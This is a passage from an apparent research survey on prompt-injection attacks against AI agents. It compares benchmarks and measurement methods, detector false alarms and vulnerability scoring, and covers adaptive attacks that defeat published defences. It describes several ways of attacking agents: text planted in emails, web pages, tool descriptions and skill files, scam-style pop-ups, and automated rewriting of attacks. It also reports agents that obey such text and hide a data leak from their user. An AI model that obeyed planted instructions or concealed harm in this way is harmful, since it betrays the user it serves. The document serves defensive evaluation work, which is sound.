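Attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 at the same rate, 50%, but for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got lost or made mistakes in 22 of the 25 tests where the attack failed. Opus 4.6 reached the malicious text every time and recognised it as an attack in half the tests. Attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Opus 4.5, which was capable enough to carry them out and seldom recognised them. These percentages come from tests selected because they had worked before, so they are too high to represent the whole benchmark, let alone everyday use.

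*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) similarly separates agents that ignore the planted goal, explicitly reject it, or attempt it and fail. In its tests, agents ignored most of the failed attacks, so a low success rate doesn't show that the agents noticed anything wrong.

### Large configurable platforms

The email case at the start of this section is one of 6,682 in DTap, which imitates more than 50 services across 14 areas of work, including finance, travel, medicine and web browsing. Of the 6,682 cases, 2,806 are ordinary tasks, 1,998 involve an honest user and an outside attacker, and 1,878 involve a malicious user. Researchers can plant text in emails, reviews and documents, in the descriptions of the agent's tools, or in skill files, and they can combine these methods.

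Chen and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and agent software. With an honest user, attacks succeeded most often against an agent built with Google's development kit and running Gemini 3 Pro, in 55.7% of cases. The researchers call Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most robust, at 25.2%, but they also report a lower rate, 17.7%, for the open-source agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.5. The gap between the Gemini and Claude agents was wider in the 82 web-browsing cases, where attacks succeeded 62.2% of the time with Gemini and 4.5% with Claude.

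The overall figures probably overstate the risk from web pages and email, because they include attackers who can tamper with the agent's tools and skill files. When attackers could only plant text in the surrounding content, they succeeded 26.7% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 19.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

How the researchers chose the attacks also affects the results. An automated attacker revised each attack up to ten times against a substitute agent, such as one running GPT-5.1. The researchers kept the attacks that worked and replayed them unchanged against the agents under test. Using only attacks that had already succeeded against a substitute raises the measured success rates. But nobody revised the attacks against the agents under test, so a determined attacker might do better.

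DTap closely copies the pages and tools of real services, and Chen and colleagues expect its results to carry over to the real services. That seems reasonable for predicting whether an agent will obey, but less certain for predicting whether harm will follow, since a real payment company may stop a suspicious transfer and a real email provider may filter the message. Seventeen specialists spent about 16,000 hours on the platform over 20 months, and the model fees for preparing and checking the data came to about $120,000.

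### Does an attack that works on a test page work on a real one?

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, tried to answer this for AgentBait, a set of attacks that use tricks from scams aimed at people. A page might claim that the user must verify their identity, or offer a prize in return for a card number. The attacker either runs the page or inserts content into someone else's page through an advertisement or a compromised component.

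The researchers built simple template pages for five everyday activities, such as shopping and applying for jobs. A language model wrote the deceptive content, and a script inserted it at marked places in the pages. The researchers made 500 tasks by combining the five activities with five kinds of persuasion, four harmful actions, and five relationships between the deception and the user's instructions. They searched each agent's log for the harmful action, such as entering the fake card number provided for the test.

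All five agents (Browser Use, Skyvern-AI, Agent-E, LiteWebAgent and SeeAct) were open-source and ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The attacks succeeded in 67.5% of runs on average, ranging from 62.6% with Skyvern-AI to 72.0% with LiteWebAgent.

Simple pages let researchers find out why attacks succeeded. When Wu and colleagues removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" but changed nothing else on the page, attacks that relied on a trusted identity succeeded 14.3% less often. It would have been harder to attribute that drop to the words on a cluttered commercial page.

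To see whether the results depended on how simple the pages were, the researchers copied pages from 26 real websites onto their own machines and added a deceptive pop-up to each. They made four versions of each page, for a total of 104 test pages. The attack success rate was 12.4% lower than on the template pages. The researchers attribute the drop to the agents' trouble with complex pages. Some agents went to other sites, clicked the wrong element or crashed on unusual characters. Among runs in which the agent either obeyed the pop-up or refused, it obeyed more than 70% of the time.

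Wu and colleagues call this a test on real-world pages, but the agents saw copies and never visited a live site. The test is good evidence that the deception doesn't depend on bare template pages, but weak evidence of how often the attack would work on the open web. The researchers used the two kinds of persuasion and the two harmful actions that had already worked best, and they put the pop-up where the agent would meet it, at the point where it would otherwise have finished its task. The copied pages also lacked any defenses the real sites have against malicious advertisements.

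The 70% figure should also be read with caution because it excludes every run in which the agent got lost or crashed. Excluding those runs makes sense for predicting what a more capable agent might do if it were just as easy to deceive. The lower figure is the right one for the agents tested, since a crash protects the user just as well as a refusal. A stronger test would have chosen the types of attack at random and run the same attacks on both sets of pages.

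The table compares the five settings. The ratings are judgements based on how each test works.

| Test | Realism | Control | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Low: functions return text, and there are no pages to navigate | High: cases are small and easy to repeat | High: actions change only made-up data |
| TRAP | Medium: familiar sites, but with buttons that real ones might not allow | High: researchers can vary one feature at a time | High: copied sites and invented data |
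| RedTeamCUA | High: a working desktop, with text only where users can write | Medium: long tasks fail for many reasons, though tests can start at the planted text | High: the virtual machine contains any damage |
| DTap | Medium to high: close copies of many services, without all their real protections | High: every service returns to a saved state | High: payments and deletions are simulated |
| AgentBait's copied pages | Medium: real page designs with an added pop-up | Medium: complex pages cause unrelated failures, and runs take 1.8 times as long | High: nobody else can visit the pages |

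### Protecting bystanders

Isolation has to cover everything the agent can reach. RedTeamCUA's virtual machine came from OSWorld, an existing test of ordinary computer use, and the machine's browser could visit any live website. An agent under attack could have posted stolen text on a real forum or sent a harmful message to a real person. Liao and colleagues therefore ran their tests on websites they hosted themselves. They criticise another benchmark, OS-Harm, for isolating the computer but leaving its browser connected to the open web.

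The data must also be fake. The files in RedTeamCUA are all synthetic, and Wu and colleagues used no real accounts and substituted harmless files for malware. Fake data protects people even if the agent does everything the attacker wants. It also lets researchers measure a leak by searching for an invented card number instead of handling anyone's real card details.

Researchers need the real product for some tests, because a commercial browser may have protections that run on its maker's servers. They can still limit the danger by using test accounts and pages that nobody else will visit. Public pages are riskier. Korgul and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which text in a GitHub issue, a public discussion page for a software project, led OpenAI's Operator to leak private data. If such a page is open to everyone, another person's agent might read it before the researcher takes it down.

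Researchers usually tell the developers before they publish. Wu and colleagues reported AgentBait to the makers of the agents they had tested and received an acknowledgement before submitting their paper. Early notice gives developers time to respond, but a model's tendency to treat false claims as true is harder to fix than an ordinary software bug. Vendors' rules can push researchers to go further than they otherwise would. OpenAI turned down Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it lacked an end-to-end attack, and a rejection like that encourages researchers to build one.

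### Should researchers publish the attack text?

Researchers disagree about how much of their attack material to release. Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo in full. They accept that attackers could use it to develop new injections, but think the benefit of a reliable public test greatly outweighs this risk. Wu and colleagues decided to withhold their original attack text and release cleaned-up pages and task descriptions, so that others can repeat the work without receiving a ready-made attack.

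What researchers publish doesn't always match their stated policy. Korgul and colleagues write that they avoid releasing exploit-ready code or instructions, but they print samples of their attack text and promise to release the full framework. Their results give some reason for caution, because attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average. Someone who copied the few attacks that beat GPT-5, the strongest model, would have a good chance against the weaker ones.

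The best argument for openness is that outsiders can find mistakes. Because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could run and alter Agent Security Bench, they discovered that it had inflated its success rate roughly eightfold. That fault was in the harness, as was AgentDojo's overly strict check. Researchers could therefore publish the harness, tasks and scoring programs, but share the most effective attack text only with developers and other researchers who ask for it. Outsiders could still do most of the same checking, although they would have to request the text to judge how good the attacks were.

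## How is the success of an attack measured?

Two teams can test the same agent against the same planted text and publish very different success rates. One might count every run in which the agent starts to follow the attacker's instructions, while the other counts only runs in which money leaves the account. Both methods are valid, but readers can compare the rates only if they know what each team counted and what it divided by.

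### Three basic rates

Most researchers report some version of three rates that Debenedetti and colleagues defined for AgentDojo:

- Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when no attack is present.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task.

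An attack success rate means little without benign utility and utility under attack. An agent that stopped work whenever it opened a web page would have an attack success rate of zero but be of little use. Utility under attack also captures harm that the attack success rate misses, since planted text may fail to make an agent send money but still distract it from paying the user's bill. Most of the models first tested on AgentDojo lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack.

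Wang, Li and colleagues also ran 60 of the StakeBench shopping cases without an attack. The user's task went wrong 16 to 27 percentage points more often under attack, depending on the agent and model, so much of the disruption came from the attacks and not just from the agents' own mistakes.

Definitions of utility under attack differ on whether the agent gets credit for the user's task when the attack also succeeds. AgentDojo gives credit only if the run has no harmful side effects, so a successful attack lowers this rate too. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) scores the two outcomes separately, so an agent that pays the user's bill and also sends money to the attacker counts as a success for both the user's task and the attack. Separate scoring makes it easier to see how many attacks a user would probably not notice.

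### Runs, cases and scenarios

The reported success rate of an attack can vary tenfold depending on what the researcher counts. Suppose a researcher sets up 10 scenarios, such as an agent reading its user's email, and writes 5 attack texts for each. That makes 50 cases, and running each case 4 times makes 200 runs. In 8 of the scenarios, only one of the five texts works, and it works in 2 of its 4 runs. The attack then succeeds in 8% of runs, but in 16% of cases and 80% of scenarios if a single successful run is enough to count.

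The attacker then succeeds in 16 of 200 runs, or 8%. If a case counts as a success when any of its runs succeeds, the rate is 8 of 50, or 16%. If a scenario counts as a success when any of its texts works at least once, the rate is 8 of 10, or 80%. The 8% describes the risk to a user whose agent reads one of these texts once. The 80% is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve by trying several texts and keeping the best.

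Published studies use all of these units. RedTeamCUA counts an attack as successful if it works in any of three runs. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes try a collection of attacks on one case and count a success if any of them works. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, reports success on the first attempt separately from success on any attempt, so readers can see how much the extra attempts helped. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, recommends including the unit in the metric's name, as in "per-run ASR" or "per-message ASR".

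Researchers must also decide how to count runs in which the agent never encountered the planted text. *MetaPI* (2026) reports one success rate for all attacks in a fixed set and another that excludes attacks it can confirm never reached their intended place. If 30 of 100 attacks succeeded and 40 were confirmed not to have arrived, the first rate would be 30% and the second 50%. The first better shows how often users come to harm, and the second how readily the agent obeys the planted text. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) labels a run inconclusive if the agent neither encountered the text nor gave a warning.

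### Starting to follow an attack and completing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents that start to follow an attacker's instructions go on to complete the attacker's goal. It tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacker could write posts, comments and issues (public notes about a software project), but couldn't change anything else on the page.

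The user asked for something simple, such as upvoting a post. The planted text was meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as delete the user's project or change the email address on the account. There were 21 harmful goals, and each site had two user tasks. The researchers presented each attack both as plain text and inside a link, which made 84 cases.

Each case received two scores. For the first, GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the attack had diverted it from the user's task. For the second, a program checked whether the site had ended up in the state the attacker wanted. The table gives the results for each model in the set-up where attacks diverted it most often.

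| Model | Agent started to follow the attack | Agent completed the attacker's goal | Agent completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 4% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 6% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 4% | 61% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 17% | 70% |

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026), a later audit, summarises WASP's results as 58.3% for starting the attacker's goal and 0 to 17% for completing it. Both figures match the original, but the 58.3% is for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent alone, while the range covers every agent tested. The Claude agent completed the attacker's goal in 5 of the 84 cases, or 6%.

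Evtimov and colleagues went through one set of GPT-4o runs by hand to see where the attacks failed. In nearly half of them, the agent's first action after reading the planted text helped the attacker. The agent then often became confused or went back to the user's task. In one run, it opened the account settings, as the attacker wanted, and then tried to return to the comment the user had asked for. It had lost the address of the page, so it completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

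Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence" and warn that attacks may succeed more often as agents improve. Recent agents do get further. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) divides an attack into three stages: reaching the page the attack leads to, interacting with that page, and doing what the attacker wanted there. One type of agent, tested without a defence, reached the page in every run. It stopped there in 15.3% of runs, interacted without completing the attack in 0.8%, and completed the attack in about 84%. The attacks differ from WASP's, so comparing the two sets of results can't show how much agents have changed.

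WASP is still used, for example in *Heads of Security* (2026). A low completion rate on it today could mean that a model resists attacks well or that WASP's fixed attacks are out of date. *ceLLMate* (2025) argues that these attacks are too weak to test a defence properly. It tested its own defence without a model, using 12 scripts that carry out WASP's GitLab goals directly, as a fully hijacked agent would. This shows whether the safeguards hold once an agent has obeyed an attack, but not how often agents obey.

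The same gap appears in other kinds of attack. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites AgentPoison, whose success rate was 81.2% when measured as the agent retrieved the planted material and 62.6% when measured at the end. The survey recommends that researchers publish the final rate alongside any earlier one and state the denominator.

### Why an incapable agent can look secure

Attacks diverted the table's GPT-4o-mini agent in more than half the cases, but it never completed an attacker's goal. Counting only completed goals would therefore make it the most secure of the five agents. It also failed at 70% of the user's tasks, which needed only a click or a short comment.

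Utility under attack can hide this problem if the user's tasks are much easier than the attacker's goals. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent completed 56% of WASP's simple tasks, but only 2% of a harder set of ordinary tasks on the same two sites with no attack present. An agent that can upvote a post may be unable to create an access key, copy it and send it to a stranger. AgentDojo includes the most direct check of whether an agent can achieve the attacker's goal, which is to give it that goal as an ordinary request.

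*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) used a simpler check of ten trivial tasks that any working agent should complete. One small open model failed all ten because it wrote ordinary text instead of calling its tools. Shaw recorded its security as unmeasurable, which is more accurate than giving it an attack success rate of zero.

An agent can also look vulnerable because it is incapable of doing its tasks. Some attacks aim only to make the agent stop, for example by telling it that the task is already done. In Saban's tests, one such attack appeared to succeed against a GPT-4o agent, giving a success rate of one in six. But the agent had completed none of the ordinary tasks in that set, so it would have failed without the attack. Saban treats the result as a measurement error.

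A faulty test can make an agent look less capable than it is. Shaw audited a benchmark whose tasks referred to files that didn't exist in the test environment. When an agent couldn't find a file, the scoring program recorded that a defence had wrongly blocked a legitimate request, even when there was no defence. An earlier report on the benchmark had concluded that Gemma 4 12B, an open model, couldn't use tools at all, but the model passed all ten of Shaw's trivial tasks.

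### How a test decides that an attack worked

The most reliable evidence that an attack succeeded is usually what the agent did. A program can check the record of the agent's actions or, as in DTap, the final state of the accounts. These checks take few resources to run and produce consistent results, but they can repeat the same error each time.

Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs under two rules. The first, taken from the audited benchmark, counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, such as a database query. This gave an attack success rate of 21.7%. The second rule also checked what the agent had used the tool for, and the rate fell to 1.2%. The first rule had wrongly counted 53 runs as successful attacks. Many of the users' tasks needed the same tools as the attacks, so an agent could meet the first rule's condition just by doing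 the user's task.

The benchmark also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 planted texts but still counted each one as an attack, a fault that could not have been spotted from the results. An earlier report had put the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at 62.8%. After the faults were repaired, the model read the planted text in 41 of the 43 cases and obeyed it in none.

This is one person's audit of one unnamed benchmark, so it can't establish how common such faults are, though Agent Security Bench had a similar error. Shaw also doesn't claim that the Llama model is safe, because the test used fixed attacks that nobody had adapted to it.

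Programs can also miss attacks that worked. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of the five benchmarks it reviewed relied mainly on strict yes-or-no checks, such as an exact text match. If an agent leaks a private file by sending the attacker a summary in its own words, an exact match won't detect the leak.

Another method is to plant a marker, a distinctive string that should appear in the agent's output only if the attack has worked. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) looks for a chosen "witness word" in the model's reply. Saban's markers include invented employee numbers and web addresses ending in ".test", which no real website uses. Markers work well for detecting leaks and simple acts of obedience, but a plain text search can mistake a warning for a success, because an agent may have to repeat a suspicious address to warn its user about it. In one of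 Saban's runs, the agent partly obeyed the planted text by copying the format of an employee number with X's in place of the digits, but it didn't leak anything.

A language model can judge outcomes that are hard to check with a program, such as whether a reply misled the user, but it can also make mistakes or be manipulated by the planted text. *Beyond Instruction Override* limits this risk by using programs to check the agent's actions and a model only for free text. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, sees only the relevant passage, such as the body of one email, and answers a yes-or-no question about it three times, with the majority answer taken as the result. The attacker may still have influenced that passage, but the judge sees a much smaller amount of hostile text than it would in the whole run.

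*LivePI* (2026) gives its judge, GPT-5.3, the full record of the run and any evidence from programs. The judge decides separately whether the attack influenced the agent and whether the attacker achieved the goal. Because the record includes whatever the agent read, *LivePI* instructs the judge not to count an attack as successful merely because the planted text appears there. A judge with the whole record can follow a complicated attack better than one that sees a single passage, but it is also exposed to more of the attacker's words.

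Some tests also require the agent to keep the attack secret. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest with 41 scenarios. In 32 of them, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed the harmful action and a language model scored the agent's visible reply above 7 out of 10 on every criterion, which always included concealment. An agent that sent the attacker a file and then told its user about it would therefore not count as compromised, so the contest's success rate is lower than it would be if only the action counted. Concealment matters because a user who knows about a leak can change a password or call the bank. In the only successful attack on GPT-5.6 Terra in Shaw's tests, the agent leaked the data and told the user only that the task was done.

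### Repeated tries

An attack that rarely works can still be worth attempting, because the attacker can repeat it. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 100, this is about 63%. An attacker could get 100 tries by sending 100 emails, or by planting one comment on a page that 100 agents read.

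Real tries may not be independent. A 1% success rate could mean that the attack has a 1% chance of working each time, whatever the task, in which case the 63% figure is right. But it could also mean that the attack always works on one task in 100 and never on the others. An attacker who repeated it 100 times against a single task picked at random would then still have only a 1% chance of success. Tries also affect one another if a vendor notices the first few and blocks the page, or if the attacker improves the text after each failure.

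*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows that repeated attempts can raise an attack's measured success rate. It was first published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI staff used AgentDojo to attack an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with five different attacker goals. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25 attempts.

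If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, and the average success rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. The most likely explanation for the remaining 20% is that some attacks hardly ever worked, however often the staff repeated them. The single-attempt rate therefore underestimated what a persistent attacker could do, and applying the formula to the average overestimated it.

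The average also combined goals that varied widely in seriousness. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The worst was to email the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI found that agents often ran a malicious script that could give an attacker control of the computer, but less often stole large amounts of data. A developer who saw only the 57% average wouldn't know which problem to fix first.

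For users, the useful figure is the chance that the agent resists an attack every time. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) uses a measure called pass^k, the estimated chance that all of k independent trials of a task succeed. If c of a task's n trials succeed, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For example, if success means resisting the attack and an agent resists in 8 of 10 trials, the estimated chance that it resists three times in a row is 56/120, or about 47%. The benchmark calculates pass^k for each task and then averages the results, so it doesn't assume that all tasks are equally risky.

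### What zero successes can prove

Saban recorded no successes in 140 attacks on two 2026 models, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the attacks worked 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no successes in 140 independent runs would be 0.99^140, or about 24%.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. The Clopper-Pearson method, a cautious choice for small counts, gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0 to 2.6% for this result. The upper end is the success rate p at which 140 straight failures would have a 2.5% probability, so (1 − p)^140 = 0.025. Because a rate can't be below zero, some researchers put the whole 5% at the upper end, which gives a limit of 2.1%. Either limit is legitimate if the researcher says which one it is.

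At a success rate of 2.6%, an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once about 93% of the time. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%, a researcher would need about 370 runs without a success, and to bring it down to 0.1%, about 3,700. Long browsing tasks take time and money, so few studies are that large.

Small tests also make it hard to compare defences. One of Shaw's 43 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra, a rate of 2.3%, with a 95% interval (calculated by a different method) of 0.4% to 12.1%. One of the defences reduced the count to zero, but Shaw notes that the difference could easily be due to chance. A researcher would need 62 attacks with a defence and 62 without it to reliably detect even a fall in the success rate from 60% to 35%.

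The interval accounts only for chance variation between runs. It assumes that the runs are independent, which they may not be if many of them reuse the same few texts. It also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, so a new attack could succeed more than 2.6% of the time.

### Why most of a good detector's alarms can be false

Attack detectors need their own measures. *BrowseSafe++* defines recall as the share of attacked pages that the detector flags, the false-positive rate as the share of harmless pages that it flags, and precision as the share of flagged pages that contain an attack. Recall and the false-positive rate depend on the detector and the kind of page, while precision also depends on how common attacks are.

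If 1 page in 10,000 contains an attack, 100,000 pages would contain about 10 attacks. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would catch 9 or 10 of them, but it would also flag about 5,000 of the other 99,990 pages. Only about one alarm in 530 would be real. In a laboratory test where half the pages contained attacks, the same detector would have a precision of 95%.

If the browser blocked every flagged page, its user would lose access to 1 in 20 harmless pages and would probably turn the detector off. If it asked the user each time, the user would soon get used to clicking through the warnings. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would cut the false alarms to about 100, and roughly 1 in 12 alarms would be real. Accuracy, the share of all pages classified correctly, is useless here because a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

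The figure of 1 page in 10,000 is an assumption. Attacks could be much rarer on the web as a whole and much more common in email from strangers, so the same detector might be worth using in one place and not in the other.

### Scores for severity and exploitation

Security teams can't fix every flaw at once, so they use several public systems to decide which to fix first. Most of these systems rely on the CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability its own number.

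| System | What it measures | Where it fits agents badly |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | How severe a flaw is, from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker would reach it, what the attack requires and how much damage it could do | It has no place for an attack that works on some runs and fails on others |
| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | The estimated chance that someone will try to exploit a catalogued flaw in the next 30 days | It covers only flaws with a CVE number, and learns from past attacks on mostly ordinary software |
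| CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list | Whether there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited a catalogued flaw | A model's tendency to obey planted text may never get a CVE number |
| OWASP's AIVSS (an AI vulnerability scoring system) | Severity, with added factors for AI agents such as autonomy | An agent's powers don't reveal how often an attack on it works |

CVSS works well for a conventional bug in an agent's software, such as the flaw that let a specially written address bypass Browser Use's list of permitted sites. It is harder to apply to prompt injection. For example, the score depends partly on whether the attack needs a user to do something. If a person asks for a summary and the agent then clicks a malicious link, assessors might disagree about whether the user's request counts, and so give different scores.

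EPSS and the CISA list are meant to add information about real attacks. But both cover only flaws with a catalogue entry, which normally describes a specific flaw in specific versions of a product. A company can change the model behind its browser without releasing a new version, and the same planted text may then work more or less often. Attacks on agents are also harder to observe. Security systems can recognise the traffic from many conventional attacks, but a malicious product review looks like any other review. The absence of an agent's flaw from the CISA list is therefore very weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it. Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, an article for the security company Spektion, also argues that methods based on CVE numbers were not designed for AI agents.

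OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, is developing AIVSS to fill part of this gap. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, an introduction to the project, describes AIVSS as a complement to CVSS that adds measures of autonomy, manipulation of an agent's goals and weaknesses in systems of several agents. OWASP expects organisations to use the scores when deciding whether to keep an agent running, limit its features or withdraw it. Including autonomy is sensible because an agent that can spend money unsupervised can do more damage than one that only summarises pages. But if two agents have the same powers and one obeys planted text ten times as often, a company needs measured attack success rates to tell them apart.

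## How much more often do attacks succeed when the attacker can adapt them?

Many benchmarks use static attacks, which are texts that researchers replay unchanged against every agent. A real attacker can adapt an attack by rewriting text that fails and trying again. Adapted attacks can succeed far more often. *BrowseSafe++*, published in October 2026, found that injections copied from real websites succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model attacked. After revision, they succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%.

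*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". Machine-learning researchers often use it for an attacker who knows how a defence works, and security researchers for one who refines an attack by trying it repeatedly on the target. An attacker can do both. Most of the figures below are for attacks refined through repeated attempts.

### Why tests with fixed attacks mislead

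In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

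The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that remind the model which text to trust. An automated search that kept rewriting the attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against the same defences. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

Knowing how the defence worked also helped the attacker. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and checks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

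Such gaps arise mainly because developers often build a defence around known attacks. If they then test it on similar attacks, they learn only whether it stops those, and a real attacker can choose a different one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show a defence is broken but can never prove it is sound.

The researchers did not try to measure how much work an attacker would need. They assumed a large computing budget, as security researchers usually do, and they consider a defence inadequate if an attack can defeat it with a day of computing on a cluster of processors. They also let the search use each detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not be able to see. The success rates are good evidence that these defences can fail, but whether a flaw can be exploited in the real world also depends on how much effort the attack takes.

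### Collecting attacks from real websites

Most benchmarks use attacks that researchers invented. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, worked with researchers at Purdue and Rutgers universities to build a benchmark mainly from attacks already planted on websites. It contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, each made up of a page with an injection and the same page without it. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a live website that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 pairs reuse injections from an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe.

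The researchers started with about 1.15 million suspect pages. A classifier had flagged roughly half of them, and the rest contained phrases typical of injections. After removing duplicates, they had three models each vote twice on whether a page tried to redirect an agent. They kept pages that received at least four of the six votes, which left 58,036, or 5.3%. That figure doesn't show how common injections are on the web, because the researchers only looked at suspect pages.

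A model then replaced the names, brands and account details on each page with fictional ones but left the injection unchanged. Another model checked the rewritten pages, and people checked about a tenth of them. The researchers put the injection back and produced each page in four forms: HTML, Markdown (a simplified text format), an accessibility tree and a screenshot. They dropped any pair whose injection was missing from one of the four.

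Each attacked page has a clean copy that differs only in the injection. This prevents the common mistake of drawing attacked and clean pages from different kinds of sites. If attacked pages came mostly from forums and clean pages mostly from news sites, a detector could score well by recognising forums.

The collection includes a live injection only if the classifier or one of 25 text patterns flagged it and most of the three models then labeled it an injection. This leaves out subtler injections, a bias that the clean copies can't remove, so detectors would probably do worse on the open web than on this benchmark.

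Any fixed collection of injections also becomes outdated as new combinations of technique, position on the page and goal appear. The researchers had seen 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026.

### Models that recognise an attack and follow it anyway

The researchers first asked 16 models to pick out the attacked pages. The table compares four of them with BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector the researchers trained, on the HTML versions of 18,350 test pages. The middle column is calculated from the accuracy and false-positive rates they published.

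| Detector | Attacked pages caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4% |

GPT-6 Astra flagged one harmless page in seven, which is too many for an automatic filter. BrowseSafe-Guard did much better, although it wrongly flagged 7.4% of clean pages in Markdown. Its training pages also came from the same process as the test pages, which gave it an advantage.

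Fifteen of the models then acted as agents and carried out a user's task on the attacked pages. They followed the injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of those (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page as an attack in the separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5.

A model that can identify an attack when asked to look for one may therefore follow it while doing another task. But most of these models flagged well over half of all attacked pages, so a large share of the injections they followed was bound to be on flagged pages. The same models would also stop many harmless pages, so the 74% doesn't mean that a warning step would remove three quarters of the danger without drawbacks.

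"Followed" also covers much more than successful attacks, because the model acting as judge counted partial obedience, such as adopting a tone or language requested only in the injection. The agents also had instructions to finish the job without pausing for confirmation, which many commercial products would not allow for sensitive actions.

### What up to 64 tries achieved

For the adaptive test, the researchers sampled 1,024 tasks and ran seven models as agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with invented data. The first try used the original injection. After each failure, other models studied what the agent had done and rewrote the injection. The search ended when one try succeeded or the attacker had made 64 tries. The researchers set the criterion for success before each search began.

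| Model attacked | Original injection, one try | Up to 64 tries, goals that change something | Up to 64 tries, goals that only alter the answer | Up to 64 tries, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
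| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

The table splits the 64-try results by what the attacker wanted. Some goals required only that the agent tell the user something the attacker had chosen. Others required a change in the sandbox, such as to its files or messages. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted the second kind much better than the first. For someone worried about deleted files or stolen money, the relevant figures are 7.90% and 28.52%, although a false answer can also be harmful if the user acts on it.

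Whether attacks succeeded depended a lot on the task. Attackers beat Sonnet 5 on about 314 tasks, and on 284 of those (about 90%) they also beat the other six models.

The original injection got one try and the revised versions got up to 63 more, so some of the increase could have come from repetition alone. Against Kimi K2, if a fixed text works 0.59% of the time on average, replaying it 64 times would succeed on at most about 32% of tasks. Attackers reached 95%, so revising the text must have made a big difference. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives a limit of 73%, which is more than the attackers achieved, so it can't rule out repetition as the explanation. Repetition probably helps less than these limits suggest, since repeated tries at one task are rarely independent.

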